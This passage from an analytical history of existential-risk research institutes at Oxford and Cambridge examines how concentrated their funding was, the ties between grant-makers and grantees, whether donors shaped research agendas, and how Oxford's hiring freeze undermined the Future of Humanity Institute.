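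Open Philanthropy also paid for offices that FHI shared with other organisations. It recommended $776,271 to Oxford and the Centre for Effective Altruism for a new office also used by the Forethought Foundation and the Global Priorities Institute, according to Open Philanthropy. Effective Ventures received a further £1.5m for shared space in December 2022 (date from Longterm Wiki's *Effective Ventures Foundation*). Together, these grants were worth about $2.6m. They are not included in the $20.4m because FHI was only one of the groups that benefited.

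### What the money built

FHI had about 40 staff at its peak. Its earlier budget of £1m a year would have provided £25,000 for each of them, too little to cover a researcher's salary and the other costs of employment. FHI still had its European and Leverhulme money, but only Open Philanthropy's awards were large enough to explain most of the growth.

GovAI, the largest team, began when Dafoe joined FHI in 2017. His research agenda, published the next year, listed questions for the new field to work on. An FHI workshop on how people might misuse AI led to a widely read 2018 report, with contributors from other institutions. That year Jeffrey Ding published a study of China's AI capabilities that challenged common beliefs about China's competition with the United States. Members of the group later proposed a "windfall clause", under which companies that made enormous profits from advanced AI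 would share the benefits widely.

These projects addressed one of Open Philanthropy's doubts, since FHI now had a group that worked mainly on policy. The 2017 grant had paid for part of GovAI and the 2018 award was meant to help it keep and recruit staff, but it is harder to say which grant paid for a particular report. GovAI left Oxford in 2021 and became an independent organisation.

The biosecurity team grew from Millett's post. Its researchers attended meetings of the Biological Weapons Convention in Geneva and studied when publishing a biological discovery might help someone cause harm. They also worked on ways to trace an engineered pathogen to the laboratory that made it. In early 2020 the team warned the rest of FHI about the new coronavirus and advised everyone to prepare to work from home. FHI researchers then set up the Epidemic Forecasting Project, which advised officials in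 several countries and reached 10,000 users a day.

Many people applied for jobs at FHI, but staff often thought the candidates had interests that were too narrow and cared too little about connecting their research to other people's. FHI set up the Research Scholars Programme in response, giving early-career researchers two years at the institute to learn and contribute to its work. The doctoral scholarships were for students already at Oxford whose subjects were close to FHI's, and they attracted people from law, engineering, computer science, clinical medicine and zoology.

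Open Philanthropy spent heavily on training young researchers at FHI. The three later awards for doctoral students and early-career researchers come to about $5.6m, more than a quarter of the total, and the scholars' programme was also one of the largest items in the 2018 award. Teaching young researchers to work across disciplines was a sensible use of the money if the field lacked suitable people, as FHI believed. Former scholars could also take what they had learned to other organisations, so the benefits did not depend on FHI's survival.

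The growth crowded FHI's offices in Littlegate House. A floor plan from October 2019, when they were at their fullest, shows desks in every available corner and visitors working in the meeting rooms. FHI moved to Trajan House, a converted school building, during the pandemic. By the time its staff could use the new offices normally, the hiring freeze had begun and researchers were leaving.

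## How concentrated was the money, and how were the funders connected?

Until 2016 the Oxford Martin School was the main funder of the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI). Sandberg divides the institute's income from 2005 to 2016 into 60% from the School, 20% from the reinsurer Amlin and 20% from private donors. These are rounded shares of the amounts he lists:

| Source | Amount | Share |
|---|---|---|
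| Oxford Martin School, two awards | £2.50m | 60% |
| Amlin | £0.90m | 22% |
| Private individuals | £0.76m | 18% |
| Total | £4.16m | 100% |

If the £225,000 private supplement to the technology programme was not part of the £760,000, the School's share falls only to 57%.

The larger uncertainty is the money Sandberg leaves out. Counting the roughly £1.2m that FHI researchers won from the Future of Life Institute (FLI) in 2015 would reduce the School's share to 47%. Also counting the European Research Council's €2m, about £1.7m, would reduce it to 35%. But FHI probably spent most of both grants after 2016, so 35% is too low for the earlier period. Sandberg also omits the EU's payment for the enhancement project and a Leverhulme Trust grant for research on population ethics, which FHI had won by April 2014. A fair guess is that the School supplied about half of FHI's income over those years.

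FHI often had fewer important funders at any one time than this average suggests. *A conversation with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh on 24 April 2014* (Beckstead, 2014) recorded an annual budget of about £700,000, over 80% of it from two projects. These were almost certainly the School's technology programme and the Amlin collaboration. One of them, probably the School's, paid for Nick Bostrom's salary and FHI's visitors, conferences and websites.

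### Open Philanthropy's share from 2017

By March 2017 FHI had a wider range of funders. Besides itself, Open Philanthropy named FLI, the European Research Council, the Leverhulme Trust and several individuals. Open Philanthropy's much larger 2018 award then reduced the other funders' shares of FHI's funding, even if they gave as much as before.

From 2017, Open Philanthropy awarded FHI $20.3m, or about £15.6m at $1.30 to the pound. The other awards with known amounts are the European grant (£1.7m), FLI's second grant to Owain Evans (£0.2m), and the Survival and Flourishing Fund's support (£0.6m, including money another charity held for FHI).

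15.6 ÷ (15.6 + 1.7 + 0.2 + 0.6) = 86%

This figure is probably a little high. Oxford also received an unpublished share of the Leverhulme grant for the Centre for the Future of Intelligence (CFI). If Oxford got a quarter of that grant, which paid £1m a year for six years, Open Philanthropy's share falls to 80%. FHI also left a large part of the 2018 award unspent. If £3m of the committed money went unused, Open Philanthropy paid for about 76% of what FHI spent. Its share was probably between 75% and 85%, well above the School's share in the earlier period.

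### The largest funders at Cambridge

The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) had little money in April 2014. According to Beckstead, Jaan Tallinn had given it £60,000 to start, about half the amount reported in the later Popular Science profile. Tallinn may have given more afterwards. The centre had received another £24,000, and a donor had promised £50,000 a year, probably for three years. In total, that promise was worth more than Tallinn's first gift, but it was £20,000 a year less than the cost of one postdoctoral researcher.

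The Templeton World Charity Foundation then became CSER's largest funder by far, with two awards totalling $4.35m. Other gifts and grants of known size, including Tallinn's, come to about $0.7m, so Templeton provided 86% of the known total. If CSER received half of the $1.5m that FLI gave to the joint centre with Oxford, Templeton's share was 75%. The Isaac Newton Trust's five-year grant and the early gifts from Matt Wage and Victoria Elenowitz would lower that share further, but their amounts are not public.

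The Leverhulme Trust provided CFI's core funding. Over ten years, CFI would have had to raise £2.5m from other sources to reduce the Trust's share of its income to 80%, and £10m to reduce it to half. CFI won at least one other grant, from Templeton, but the Trust's exact share can't be calculated without the amounts of the other grants.

Each of the three institutes therefore relied heavily on a different funder. A mistake by the Leverhulme Trust would have harmed CFI without necessarily harming FHI or CSER. How much this protected the field depends on whether the funders decided separately.

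### People who worked on both sides

| Person | At the institutes | At the funders |
|---|---|---|
| Jaan Tallinn | Co-founder of CSER, 2012 | Co-founder of FLI, 2014; main donor to the Survival and Flourishing Fund from 2019 |
| Nick Beckstead | Research fellow at FHI until 2014 | Open Philanthropy, 2014–2021 |
| Daniel Dewey | AI safety researcher at FHI from 2012 | Helped to run FLI's competition, 2015; Open Philanthropy by April 2017 |
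| Andrew Snyder-Beattie | FHI for five years, latterly as director of research | Open Philanthropy by May 2020 |
| Joseph Carlsmith | Research assistant at FHI | Open Philanthropy from September 2018 |

Beckstead is the most important link because he investigated Open Philanthropy's 2017 and 2018 grants to FHI, which together made up about 70% of the money Open Philanthropy awarded the institute. In April 2014, while Beckstead was an FHI employee and a trustee of the Centre for Effective Altruism, he interviewed Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh about how much more money FHI and CSER could use. He warned readers that he might be inclined to ask easy questions. His list of questions shows that he thought FHI had wanted to hire him a year earlier but lacked the money, and that Owen Cotton-Barratt might have been in the same position.

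Later that year, while still at FHI, Beckstead was working on contract for Open Philanthropy and was due to join its full-time staff in December. A little over two years later he recommended the £1.6m grant. He then investigated Open Philanthropy's 2018 award, and one of the largest parts of that award paid for a training programme under Cotton-Barratt. While at Open Philanthropy he also chaired the US board of the Centre for Effective Altruism, according to the centre's *Nick Beckstead*. Open Philanthropy funded the centre too.

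Beckstead's 2017 assessment criticised FHI for giving junior researchers too little supervision, a problem he was well placed to know about as a former research fellow there. His history with FHI does not show that he treated it too kindly, but his main reason for the grant was his high opinion of Bostrom, his former director. An investigator who had never worked for Bostrom would have been a better check on that opinion, though they might have reached the same view.

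The 2017 grant page does not mention that Beckstead had worked at FHI, but this is weak evidence about what Open Philanthropy's decision-makers knew. The funder's *Relationship Disclosure Policy* requires staff to report relevant relationships internally before anyone approves a grant. In August 2017 it generally stopped publishing these reports and removed most of the old ones, partly to protect the privacy of staff and grantees. Outsiders therefore cannot tell from a grant page whether the investigator had a connection with the institute.

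Dewey's position was also awkward. A donation from Alexander Tamas was due to pay for his fellowship at FHI until summer 2015, and he was helping FLI run its competition in the first half of that year, so the two jobs may have overlapped. The competition's largest award went to FHI and CSER, although a panel had ranked the proposals. Dewey later helped Open Philanthropy judge how well the competition had worked. Open Philanthropy disclosed at the start of its assessment that he had helped run the competition.

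Tallinn founded both FLI and one of the two institutes that shared FLI's largest grant. Open Philanthropy's accounts of the selection describe the work of Dario Amodei and Howie Lempel but do not mention Tallinn, so they contain no sign that he influenced the result.

The other two moves are less relevant to the grants. Carlsmith joined Open Philanthropy as a research analyst two months after the 2018 award. Snyder-Beattie had developed FHI's programmes, including biosecurity, according to The Org's *Andrew Snyder-Beattie*, before he took charge of Open Philanthropy's biosecurity work. Levine (2020) introduced him as a recent recruit in *New Staff in Communications, Grants, Operations, Programs, and Research (2020)*. His knowledge of FHI would have been useful at Open Philanthropy, but nothing indicates that he decided FHI's grants.

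Ó hÉigeartaigh connected the institutes. He joined FHI in 2011 and became its senior academic manager. In April 2014 he was increasing his time at CSER from 30% to 80% and keeping the other 20% for FHI. He became CSER's executive director, worked on the bid for CFI and developed one of its research programmes. In the 2014 interview he said FHI might set up a joint programme with CSER, FLI or both if it had several million pounds. FLI funded a joint centre on AI the following year, though with much less money.

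### Funders behind other funders

In 2017 Open Philanthropy named FLI as another of FHI's funders, but it had itself supplied about a sixth of the money for FLI's 2015 grants. If it paid the same share of every grant, about $250,000 of the joint centre's $1.5m came from Open Philanthropy. It also supported FLI directly. Open Philanthropy's *Future of Life Institute general support* describes a grant for FLI's work in 2016. Beckstead investigated a later grant of $100,000, which Open Philanthropy said was mainly to help FLI run another competition.

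Tallinn's money also reached the institutes directly and through two intermediaries, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and the charity that supported their work from outside the universities. A change in his views or wealth could therefore affect all three sources, even though a list of donors might show them separately.

Other funders depended on one another through matching. In 2014 a foundation that usually paid half the cost of a project had shown interest in CSER. Ó hÉigeartaigh hoped to cover the other half of the first year's cost with small private gifts, so that each £1 given might bring in another £1 from the foundation. The foundation's decision would then have depended partly on what others had already given.

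### Why the number of funders can mislead

An institute with several funders seems to have passed several tests. Suppose that three funders each wrongly approve 20% of the weak proposals they see. If they judge separately, the chance that all three approve a particular weak proposal is

0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008, or 0.8%

If all three follow the same adviser, the chance is 20%, because one mistake by the adviser is enough. If they follow the adviser half the time and otherwise judge separately, the chance is about 10%, still 13 times as high as with fully separate judgments. Similarly, good proposals that a shared adviser dislikes may find no funder.

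This can happen even without a shared adviser, if funders read the same material, talk to the same people or copy one another. FHI wrote progress reports for its institutional funders, but they had asked it not to keep the reports online, so a new donor had to request them. It was easier to ask someone who already funded FHI, and that person might have formed an opinion by asking another funder.

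Open Philanthropy's method also gave personal knowledge a large role. Open Philanthropy said it preferred to choose grants mainly by the people involved and to defer to them on the details of their plans. This suits exploratory research, where nobody can specify the results in advance. But it is hard to judge people's ability from a written application, and an investigator who has worked with them has much more evidence than one who has not.

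Two funders who both think that the long-term future is extremely important, and that AI is the main threat to it, will tend to like the same institute even if they have no contact. Open Philanthropy counted it in FHI's favour that its researchers held values close to effective altruism. If two funders share a mistaken view, neither is likely to notice the other's error. A sceptic would probably have given a more useful second opinion, but had less reason to fund the field.

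Adding a new funder would not necessarily have solved this problem. In November 2021 Beckstead left Open Philanthropy to run the Future Fund, which gave away money from the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. According to the EA Forum's *Nick Beckstead*, he and the rest of the team resigned a year later, when FTX collapsed. If FHI had applied to the Future Fund in 2022 to reduce its dependence on Open Philanthropy, Beckstead, who had investigated FHI's largest grant, would have been in charge.

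Some funders were outside the network. The Oxford Martin School, Amlin, the European Research Council, the Leverhulme Trust and Templeton seem to have had no comparable exchange of staff with the institutes. FHI depended heavily on the School and Amlin in 2014, but those two had different reasons for funding it and no obvious common adviser. FLI's competition also funded people outside the network. Open Philanthropy counted eight of the 37 grants as going to people or groups within effective altruism that might well have done similar work anyway. The case that connected funders lacked independent judgment is therefore strongest for FHI after 2017, and much weaker for CSER and CFI.

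### Who else could have judged the work?

Open Philanthropy answers this criticism by saying that its staff know their fields well and so sometimes know the applicants. It says it would miss some of its best opportunities if it refused every grant involving a personal connection.

The size of the field supports this answer. An early survey by Open Philanthropy named seven organisations working on global catastrophic risks in general, including FHI and CSER. The two largest were FHI and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (formerly Eliezer Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute), with about $1.1m a year each. The survey probably dates from about 2014, when FHI's £700,000 budget was worth a little over $1.1m. If none of the other five had more than that, the seven together spent at most $7.7m a year. Open Philanthropy's 2018 award to FHI was worth up to about $5.8m a year on average, three-quarters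 of that maximum.

These figures leave out research on single risks. The Skoll Global Threats Fund alone gave roughly $10m in 2011, mostly for climate change. But few people in 2014 could have assessed FHI's work on advanced AI in detail, and those who could had probably met several of FHI's nine researchers.

Expert knowledge also protects a funder from an applicant's optimism. Open Philanthropy described a "built-in tension" with groups that were both partners and fundraisers. In the 2015 competition, FLI relayed an estimate of how many first-round proposals were high quality. When Open Philanthropy and Amodei read the applications, they found significantly fewer very strong ones than the estimate had implied. A funder without expertise might have accepted the figure.

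All this is a good reason to employ people like Beckstead and Amodei, but a weaker reason to let Beckstead, a former FHI fellow, lead the investigation of FHI's largest grant. Open Philanthropy could have kept him as an adviser and given the lead to a colleague with no history at the institute, or paid two or three academics from outside the field to write separate opinions. The European Research Council and the Leverhulme Trust had found outsiders able to assess this kind of work. Outside review would have taken longer, and the reviewers might have missed things Beckstead knew, but the extra cost would have been small for an award of up to £13.4m.

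## Did the donors shape what was studied?

By 2018 the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) relied mainly on a funder whose staff knew the institute well and shared many of its concerns. This alone does not show that the funder decided what FHI studied. Funding can affect research in at least four ways, and each leaves different evidence.

| Route | How it works | What would show it |
|---|---|---|
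| Request | A donor asks for a topic and the institute takes it up | The work starts after the offer, follows the donor's terms and stops when the money does |
| Selection | A donor picks people who already favour the topic | The work is older than the money, and the donor gives the recipients' views as a reason for the grant |
| Anticipation | Researchers choose or avoid topics because of what they expect donors to like | Testimony from researchers, abandoned projects, drafts that changed before anyone applied |
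| Growth | Money lets some groups expand faster than others | One group's share of the staff rises although few people change subject |

Amlin requested the project on insurance models by bringing the problem to FHI, but few cases are this clear. When donors select which researchers to fund, they may not affect the chosen researchers at all, because those researchers wanted to do the work anyway. Selection can still change a field if people with other interests find no jobs in it.

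Donors can also change an institute's focus by funding new posts, without anyone switching subject or being told what to study. If two of an institute's ten researchers study AI and a donor pays for eight more AI researchers, the share working on AI rises from 20% to 56% (10 of 18). Donor influence is hardest to detect when researchers anticipate what donors will fund, because a researcher who drops an idea before applying leaves no application or rejection letter.

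### How FHI turned to AI

AI was on FHI's original list of subjects but was not at first a main line of research. It was one of several topics at the institute's 2008 conference on global catastrophic risks, where Eliezer Yudkowsky was among the speakers. In 2009 Nick Bostrom began a book on existential risk. According to Sandberg, the chapter on AI grew beyond its planned scope because the problem turned out to be much deeper than Bostrom had expected, and it eventually became *Superintelligence*. An internal study group discussed the drafts and produced papers of its own.

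FHI held its first conference explicitly about AI in January 2011. Participants received an early manuscript of the book, and Demis Hassabis spoke for the newly founded DeepMind. FHI hired technical AI safety researchers in 2011 and 2012. It held a second AI conference in December 2012 and a third in September 2013, where Stuart Russell gave the keynote.

All this happened before Elon Musk's gift in January 2015 and the grants that followed it, so Musk, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) and Open Philanthropy cannot have caused the turn to AI by asking for it. Sandberg's explanation is that the staff turned to AI because of its importance, but this is flattering to FHI and comes from one of its own researchers. The dates are stronger evidence because they do not depend on anyone's account of motives.

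The influence of earlier donors is harder to rule out. The Oxford Martin School's second award, in 2011, paid for research on superintelligence, but Bostrom had started his book two years earlier, and the programme covered many other technologies. FHI also received gifts from private individuals, but Sandberg does not give the dates. A gift from someone like Jaan Tallinn, who was already worried about AI, could have encouraged the change at an early stage, though there is no sign that any donor asked for it.

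The dates also don't rule out that researchers took up AI because they expected donors to fund it. FHI was short of money in 2009, and its staff had reason to think that work on AI could either help or hurt its funding. David Krueger, who had led a research group at Cambridge, said in Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* that until quite recently most academics regarded AI alignment as "very fringe". A researcher who wanted a conventional grant would therefore have avoided it. Private donors were more promising. According to Campos and Schiff's *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, the technology investor Peter Thiel was already the lead donor to Yudkowsky's institute when DeepMind's founders were looking for money. There is no testimony that Bostrom had such donors in mind, and he seems to have expanded one chapter into a book more out of curiosity than to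 raise funds.

The later record best fits the explanation that donors chose researchers whose work they already valued. Open Philanthropy's 2017 grant paid for more of what FHI already did. Open Philanthropy gave Bostrom's thinking as its main reason for the grant, and counted the researchers' values in the institute's favour.

After 2017, donors influenced FHI's research mainly by helping teams grow. Open Philanthropy's money helped the Governance of AI Program become FHI's largest team within four years. Open Philanthropy also paid for a biosecurity post because it thought FHI lacked an expert in the field, which is the closest it came to requesting a subject. But the funding also let staff set up their own groups with wide autonomy. Late in the institute's life, they began programmes that no funder had named, on whether AI systems might be sentient and on the physical limits of what a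 future civilisation could achieve. Without yearly staff numbers for each team, it is impossible to say how far AI's share of the institute rose.

### The warnings to Cremer and Kemp

In December 2021 two researchers inside these institutes published a long critique of their own field. Carla Zoe Cremer worked at FHI and Luke Kemp at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER). Cremer and Kemp (2021), in *Democratising Risk*, argued that one framework, which they called the techno-utopian approach, dominated the study of existential risk. It combines three beliefs:

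- Transhumanism holds that there is value in exploring ways of living beyond the present human form.
- Total utilitarianism holds that the right action is the one that produces the most well-being in total, so that adding happy people makes the world better.
- Strong longtermism holds that in some situations we ought to choose whatever has the best expected effect on the far future.

The three beliefs together make the number of possible future people decisive. Bostrom estimated that if our descendants colonised the nearby universe and ran simulated minds on computers, there could be 10³⁸ conscious beings per century. Expected value is the value of an outcome multiplied by its probability. An action that raised the chance of such a future by only one in a billion billion (10⁻¹⁸) would therefore be worth

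10³⁸ × 10⁻¹⁸ = 10²⁰ lives per century

That is more than ten billion times the number of people alive today. Anyone who accepts the calculation will find it very hard to justify spending on present needs instead.

The framework also affects what counts as a catastrophe. Bostrom's definition includes a permanent failure to reach technological maturity, roughly the highest feasible level of productivity and control over nature. Cremer and Kemp pointed out that both extinction in a nuclear war and a billion years of fair, sustainable life without major technical progress would then be existential catastrophes. They doubted that many people would class the two together. In a survey they cited, only 23.6% of philosophers identified with consequentialism, the family of views that includes utilitarianism. They conceded that an unpopular view may be correct, but thought it risky for a field that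 speaks for humanity to rely on one.

Cremer and Kemp wanted researchers to separate the study of how humanity might go extinct from the ethics of what would be lost, to draw on more disciplines, and to submit policy proposals to democratic deliberation. They later published the critique as a book chapter (Cremer and Kemp 2024), in which they say more bluntly that the approach they criticize is aligned with the interests of elites who are themselves adding to the risk.

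The paper offers little evidence about funders. It says that the framework "appears to resonate with key funders", cites a series of essays by Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, as an example, and lists some large gifts in a footnote. This shows that donors and researchers shared an outlook, but not that the donors created it. The dates suggest they did not, since Bostrom published his definition of existential risk in 2002 and his argument about the number of future lives in 2003, before FHI existed.

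Selection and growth could still have made the framework dominant. Cremer and Kemp counted 1,046 citations for Bostrom's papers of 2002 and 2013, against 24 for a 2018 paper that proposed a different way of thinking about these risks. They called the comparison imperfect, and it is, because Bostrom's 2002 paper had sixteen more years to collect citations.

Cremer made the more serious claim about money in *Democratising Risk—or how EA deals with critics* (2021), a forum post published with the paper. She wrote that the paper had gone through 28 versions and more than 20 reviewers, about half of whom she and her co-author had chosen because they expected scepticism. Many had been helpful, she said, but others, often senior scholars, had told the two privately that criticising central figures in effective altruism could cost them funding from sources such as Open Philanthropy. She added, "We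 don't know if these concerns are warranted." According to Cremer, some of these people had also tried to stop publication, and she and her co-author had lost friends, collaborators and mentors over the dispute.

Several funders replied in the discussion. William MacAskill, a philosopher and co-founder of effective altruism, apologised for what the authors had gone through and offered to help find funding for critical work. A grant-maker called Nick, probably Nick Beckstead, wrote that such criticism would not count against the authors or their institutions in any decision he made. A third person wrote that whoever had predicted the funders' displeasure "didn't speak for Open Philanthropy". The head of EA Funds, another grant-maker in the movement, said it was interested in funding critiques.

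These replies are fair evidence that the funders did not intend to punish the authors, and Cremer reported no case of a funder withdrawing money. But the funders were writing in public about a paper that had already attracted attention, when it would have been embarrassing to say anything else. A funder's good intentions also do not help if researchers are too afraid to propose a project. Another participant in the discussion stayed anonymous, expecting open disagreement to ruin any chance of a job or grant in the movement.

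This is the best available evidence for anticipation, but Cremer did not name the scholars who warned her, so nobody can ask them what they said or whether they had any basis for it. She was also defending her own paper against critics. Still, she was in a position to know what reviewers had told her, and the fear of offending funders seems to have been real even if the funders would not have retaliated.

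### Bad work or unwelcome work?

The paper's reception also showed how hard it is to separate judging a paper's quality from agreeing with it. A reader called Rubi thought it was poorly argued because it tried to cover too much. Rubi's main example was differential technological development, the policy of speeding up protective technologies and slowing down dangerous ones. Cremer and Kemp had questioned whether this was more feasible than banning a dangerous technology, and Rubi thought they had ignored the case for it. They replied that they were listing open questions, that the policy had little peer-reviewed support, and that nobody asked the field's favourite papers to answer every possible objection.

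A grant-maker who believes in differential development would probably see the omission as careless and reject the application, while one who doubts the idea might see the omission as a reasonable decision about length and fund the work. Both could sincerely say that they were judging only the quality of the work.

Rubi argued that funders have a responsibility not to promote bad arguments, but agreed that more diverse funders would help. Another commenter said this was because repeated rejection would be better evidence that someone's work was weak if funders were more numerous and deferred to each other less. With one main funder, a rejected researcher cannot tell whether the problem is the proposal or the funder's opinions.

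FHI and CSER later made some room for the criticism. In May 2023, researchers from several institutions met at a workshop named after both institutes, and *Statement on Pluralism in Existential Risk Studies* records their view that the field did not yet have enough variety in its methods and perspectives. By then, however, Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy had prevented FHI from hiring for three years, so the institute could not have recruited people with different views.

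### Is AI safety a monoculture?

Most studies of this question look at AI safety as a whole, which had grown far beyond Oxford and Cambridge by the time they appeared. Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, describe the field as an epistemic community, a group with shared values and ways of producing knowledge. They examined online forums, careers advice, forecasts of AI progress, research papers, and prize competitions. A student might come across the ideas in a reading group, choose a career on the movement's advice, and publish research on the forums where the next students will read it, and each step makes the shared assumptions seem more normal.

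*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) draws on this study to warn of a monoculture that relies heavily on trust and reputation. It proposes requiring researchers to publish their materials so that outsiders can challenge them. But Ahmed and colleagues did not study other groups of AI researchers in depth, so their work cannot show that AI safety is unusually uniform. They also describe funding as only one of several influences that operate together.

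Campos and Schiff put more weight on culture than on donors' preferences. In their account, researchers at FHI and Yudkowsky's institute wrote most of the early influential articles, later researchers adopted their concepts, and close relations with wealthy donors then helped the movement grow. This account combines selection and growth and seems plausible, but the chapter is unreliable on the order of events because it misdates FHI's founding to 2003.

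Research on AI safety also appears to be split from research on AI ethics, which deals with present harms such as discrimination. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) says effective altruism has heavily influenced the direction of safety research. Its analysis of more than 6,000 papers found few links between researchers in the two fields. These links do not show who paid for the papers, and the split could also come from different training or mutual dislike.

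Two other studies found more variety. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025) reviewed the research literature and found a wide range of motives and concerns, many of them unconnected with existential risk. However, much of that literature had nothing to do with the donors in question. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) reports interviews with 17 experts in the field about how advanced AI might go wrong and what should be done about it. Many gave the traditional answer, that misaligned AI systems might take over, but the interviewer met more opposition to the standard views than expected. Seventeen interviews are too few to measure how common dissent is, but they suggest that people inside the field disagree more than outsiders assume.

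### Did money lead or follow?

A better test of the donors' influence would compare the dates of grants with the dates of research. *A genealogy of AI safety* attempts this with a table of 323 events from 2005 to June 2026 and counts of papers by topic. It found that money and attention rarely came at the same time. Funding for governance came before most of the publications, which is consistent with donors having helped create that field. Work on interpretability attracted about 37 times as much attention as its roughly $1m in recorded grants would predict.

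If the recorded grants are anywhere near complete, the interpretability figure implies that philanthropists cannot have paid directly for much of that research, which weakens a popular complaint about funders. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, has called the surge of interest in one kind of interpretability misguided and blamed it on the leaders of Anthropic and associated grantmakers, according to Transformer. Companies could have paid for the research, since their spending on their own staff does not appear as grants. Donors may also have contributed to the surge by funding general training programmes whose students then chose the fashionable subject.

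The table is less useful for the early years. Its author warns that the number of events partly reflects how thoroughly each period was searched. The table also records almost no money before 2014, so it must leave out the Oxford Martin School's support for FHI. Someone relying on it would wrongly conclude that FHI turned to AI without a significant funder.

Donors can also influence research through the size of their grants. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) says that a computational paper can cost less than $1,000, while a rigorous study of how people interact with AI can cost hundreds of thousands. FLI told its 2015 finalists that small proposals were more likely to succeed. At these costs, that advice would have favoured theory and computing over large studies of human users, even if FLI had no preference between them.

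Other critics focus more on what the field leaves out. Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres argued in 2024 that transhumanism, effective altruism, longtermism and several related movements belong to a second wave of eugenics. *Whose Safety?* (2026) uses their argument to explain why AI safety researchers have paid little attention to racism against Black people, and mentions the field's overlapping funding networks. It is fair to criticize this neglect, but a movement's intellectual ancestry is weak evidence of why a particular researcher chose a topic or a particular donor funded it. FHI gave up most of its work on human enhancement around 2010, before the largest donors arrived.

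Daniel Drezner, a political scientist, argues that if traditional foundations do not pay for research on existential risk, scholars who want to work on it will turn to very rich individuals and avoid challenging them. He proposes that the foundations compete with these donors. Cambridge offers a partial test of his argument, because the Leverhulme Trust and the Templeton World Charity Foundation paid for most of the work there.

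### The opposite charge, against Cambridge

Some people in the effective altruism movement think the Cambridge centres had too little independence from their university. Oliver Habryka, who runs the LessWrong forum, made this argument in a 2024 online discussion of FHI's closure. He praised Bostrom for protecting FHI's integrity under pressure and said that CSER and the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence (CFI) had gone down a worse path. He wrote that organisations in their position easily "become a hollow shell of political correctness and vapid ideas".

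Habryka was replying to Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who had worked at all three institutes and blamed some of FHI's troubles on its poor handling of relations with the faculty. Ó hÉigeartaigh denied that the Cambridge centres had been bad for the world, but agreed they were quite different from what he would have built.

Ó hÉigeartaigh explained that he had never had Bostrom's authority. Bostrom was a professor who directed his own institute, while Ó hÉigeartaigh was far more junior when he took the CSER job, somewhat reluctantly and with Bostrom's encouragement. CSER's board of senior professors did not share his views, and at CFI he was responsible for only one of several programmes. By 2015 he could see how much this might limit him and talked to Bostrom about resigning, but Bostrom persuaded him to stay.

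Ó hÉigeartaigh also admitted that Bostrom had made some correct decisions that he would not have had the courage to stick to. He objected to treating every dispute with a university as a defence of intellectual freedom. In his experience, FHI often refused to follow administrative procedures that would have had little or no effect on its research. He thought it could have been easier to work with on those matters while remaining stubborn about ideas.

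Habryka later spoke to other people who had worked at FHI, and then said he was more sympathetic to the view that its lack of practicality had harmed both the institute and Oxford. He was conceding a point about administration, and did not withdraw his judgement of the Cambridge centres' research.

He gave no example of a project that either centre dropped or softened to please Cambridge, so the charge is difficult to assess. CFI's programme did broaden over time, but the academics who led its projects seem to have wanted this themselves. Habryka might reply that academic pressure works this way, since a centre led by professors from established disciplines will tend to study what those disciplines value. But that would be selection by the university, much as Open Philanthropy selected FHI, and it is a failure only if the resulting work was less valuable. CSER also employed Kemp while he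 wrote one of the field's most controversial papers, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the centre had become timid.

Ó hÉigeartaigh was defending his own career and said he was not free to discuss everything about the two centres, but his account of who held authority is consistent with how Cambridge set them up. It may also explain why FHI's independence is easier to see in its dealings with Oxford than with its donors. The faculty often disagreed with Bostrom about how to run an institute, while Open Philanthropy had chosen FHI largely because it admired his work, so Bostrom seldom had to choose between his own agenda and Open Philanthropy's funding.

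## Did reliance on a few donors make the institutes unstable?

An institute that relies on one large donor can fail if the donor stops giving. An institute inside a university can also fail while it still has money, if the university won't let it hire people or accept grants.

Suppose that in any year there is a 5% chance that the main donor leaves, a separate 5% chance that the host stops the institute from working, and that either event would close it. The chance of surviving ten years is then

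(0.95 × 0.95)¹⁰ = 0.36, or 36%

Even if an endowment completely removed the danger from donors, the chance of survival would rise only to 0.95¹⁰, or 60%. These percentages are invented, but at the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), the host did turn out to be a greater danger than the donors.

FHI lost a main funder in about 2015, when the Oxford Martin School's support ended, but it grew faster afterwards than before. Open Philanthropy, the next main funder, showed no sign of withdrawing. In 2021 it made three awards to FHI worth about $3.55m, and it was still paying for the institute's shared offices in December 2022, sixteen months before Oxford closed FHI.

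### The freeze

The Faculty of Philosophy stopped FHI from hiring and fundraising in 2020. According to Asterisk, the hiring freeze began late that year and shocked FHI's staff. The institute could sometimes negotiate an exception.

FHI had found it hard to use donors' money even before this. During the first wave of Covid-19, Jan Kulveit led a forecasting project at the institute and wanted to expand it to produce medium-range global forecasts, including warnings of a second wave. A philanthropic funder offered to pay. But the grant would have been too difficult for the university to accept, partly because Kulveit planned to hire outside software engineers, and the expansion did not go ahead.

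The same problem left much of the 2018 award unspent. Sandberg blames the faculty's limited administrative capacity for hiring and the freezes it then imposed. Some of the money was conditional on recruitment, so FHI could not spend all it had or claim all it was offered.

A freeze on appointments was especially damaging to an institute with short contracts. Suppose that FHI had 40 staff on three-year contracts, ending at different times, and extended 30% of them, which is Sandberg's estimate of its usual rate. About 13 contracts would end each year, and nine of those people would leave. After three years without new appointments, FHI would have 12 staff:

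40 × 0.3 = 12

The institute's reserves, which Open Philanthropy had helped build up in 2017, could cover a gap between grants but could not protect it against a ban on replacing staff who left.

The Governance of AI Program (GovAI), by then FHI's largest team, left Oxford in 2021. Sandberg, who is a partisan source, says it left to escape the faculty's restrictions and has done very well as an independent organisation, the Centre for the Governance of AI. Even so, the team was able to continue the same work outside the university, so it evidently still had ideas and willing staff.

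Others left one by one. Tanya Singh, who held several senior operations posts and sometimes worked 22-hour days, resigned in June 2022. FHI then had as many staff as when she arrived in 2017. The faculty replaced her with a part-time administrator who worked a fraction of her hours. That same year, FHI lost the ability to update its own website.

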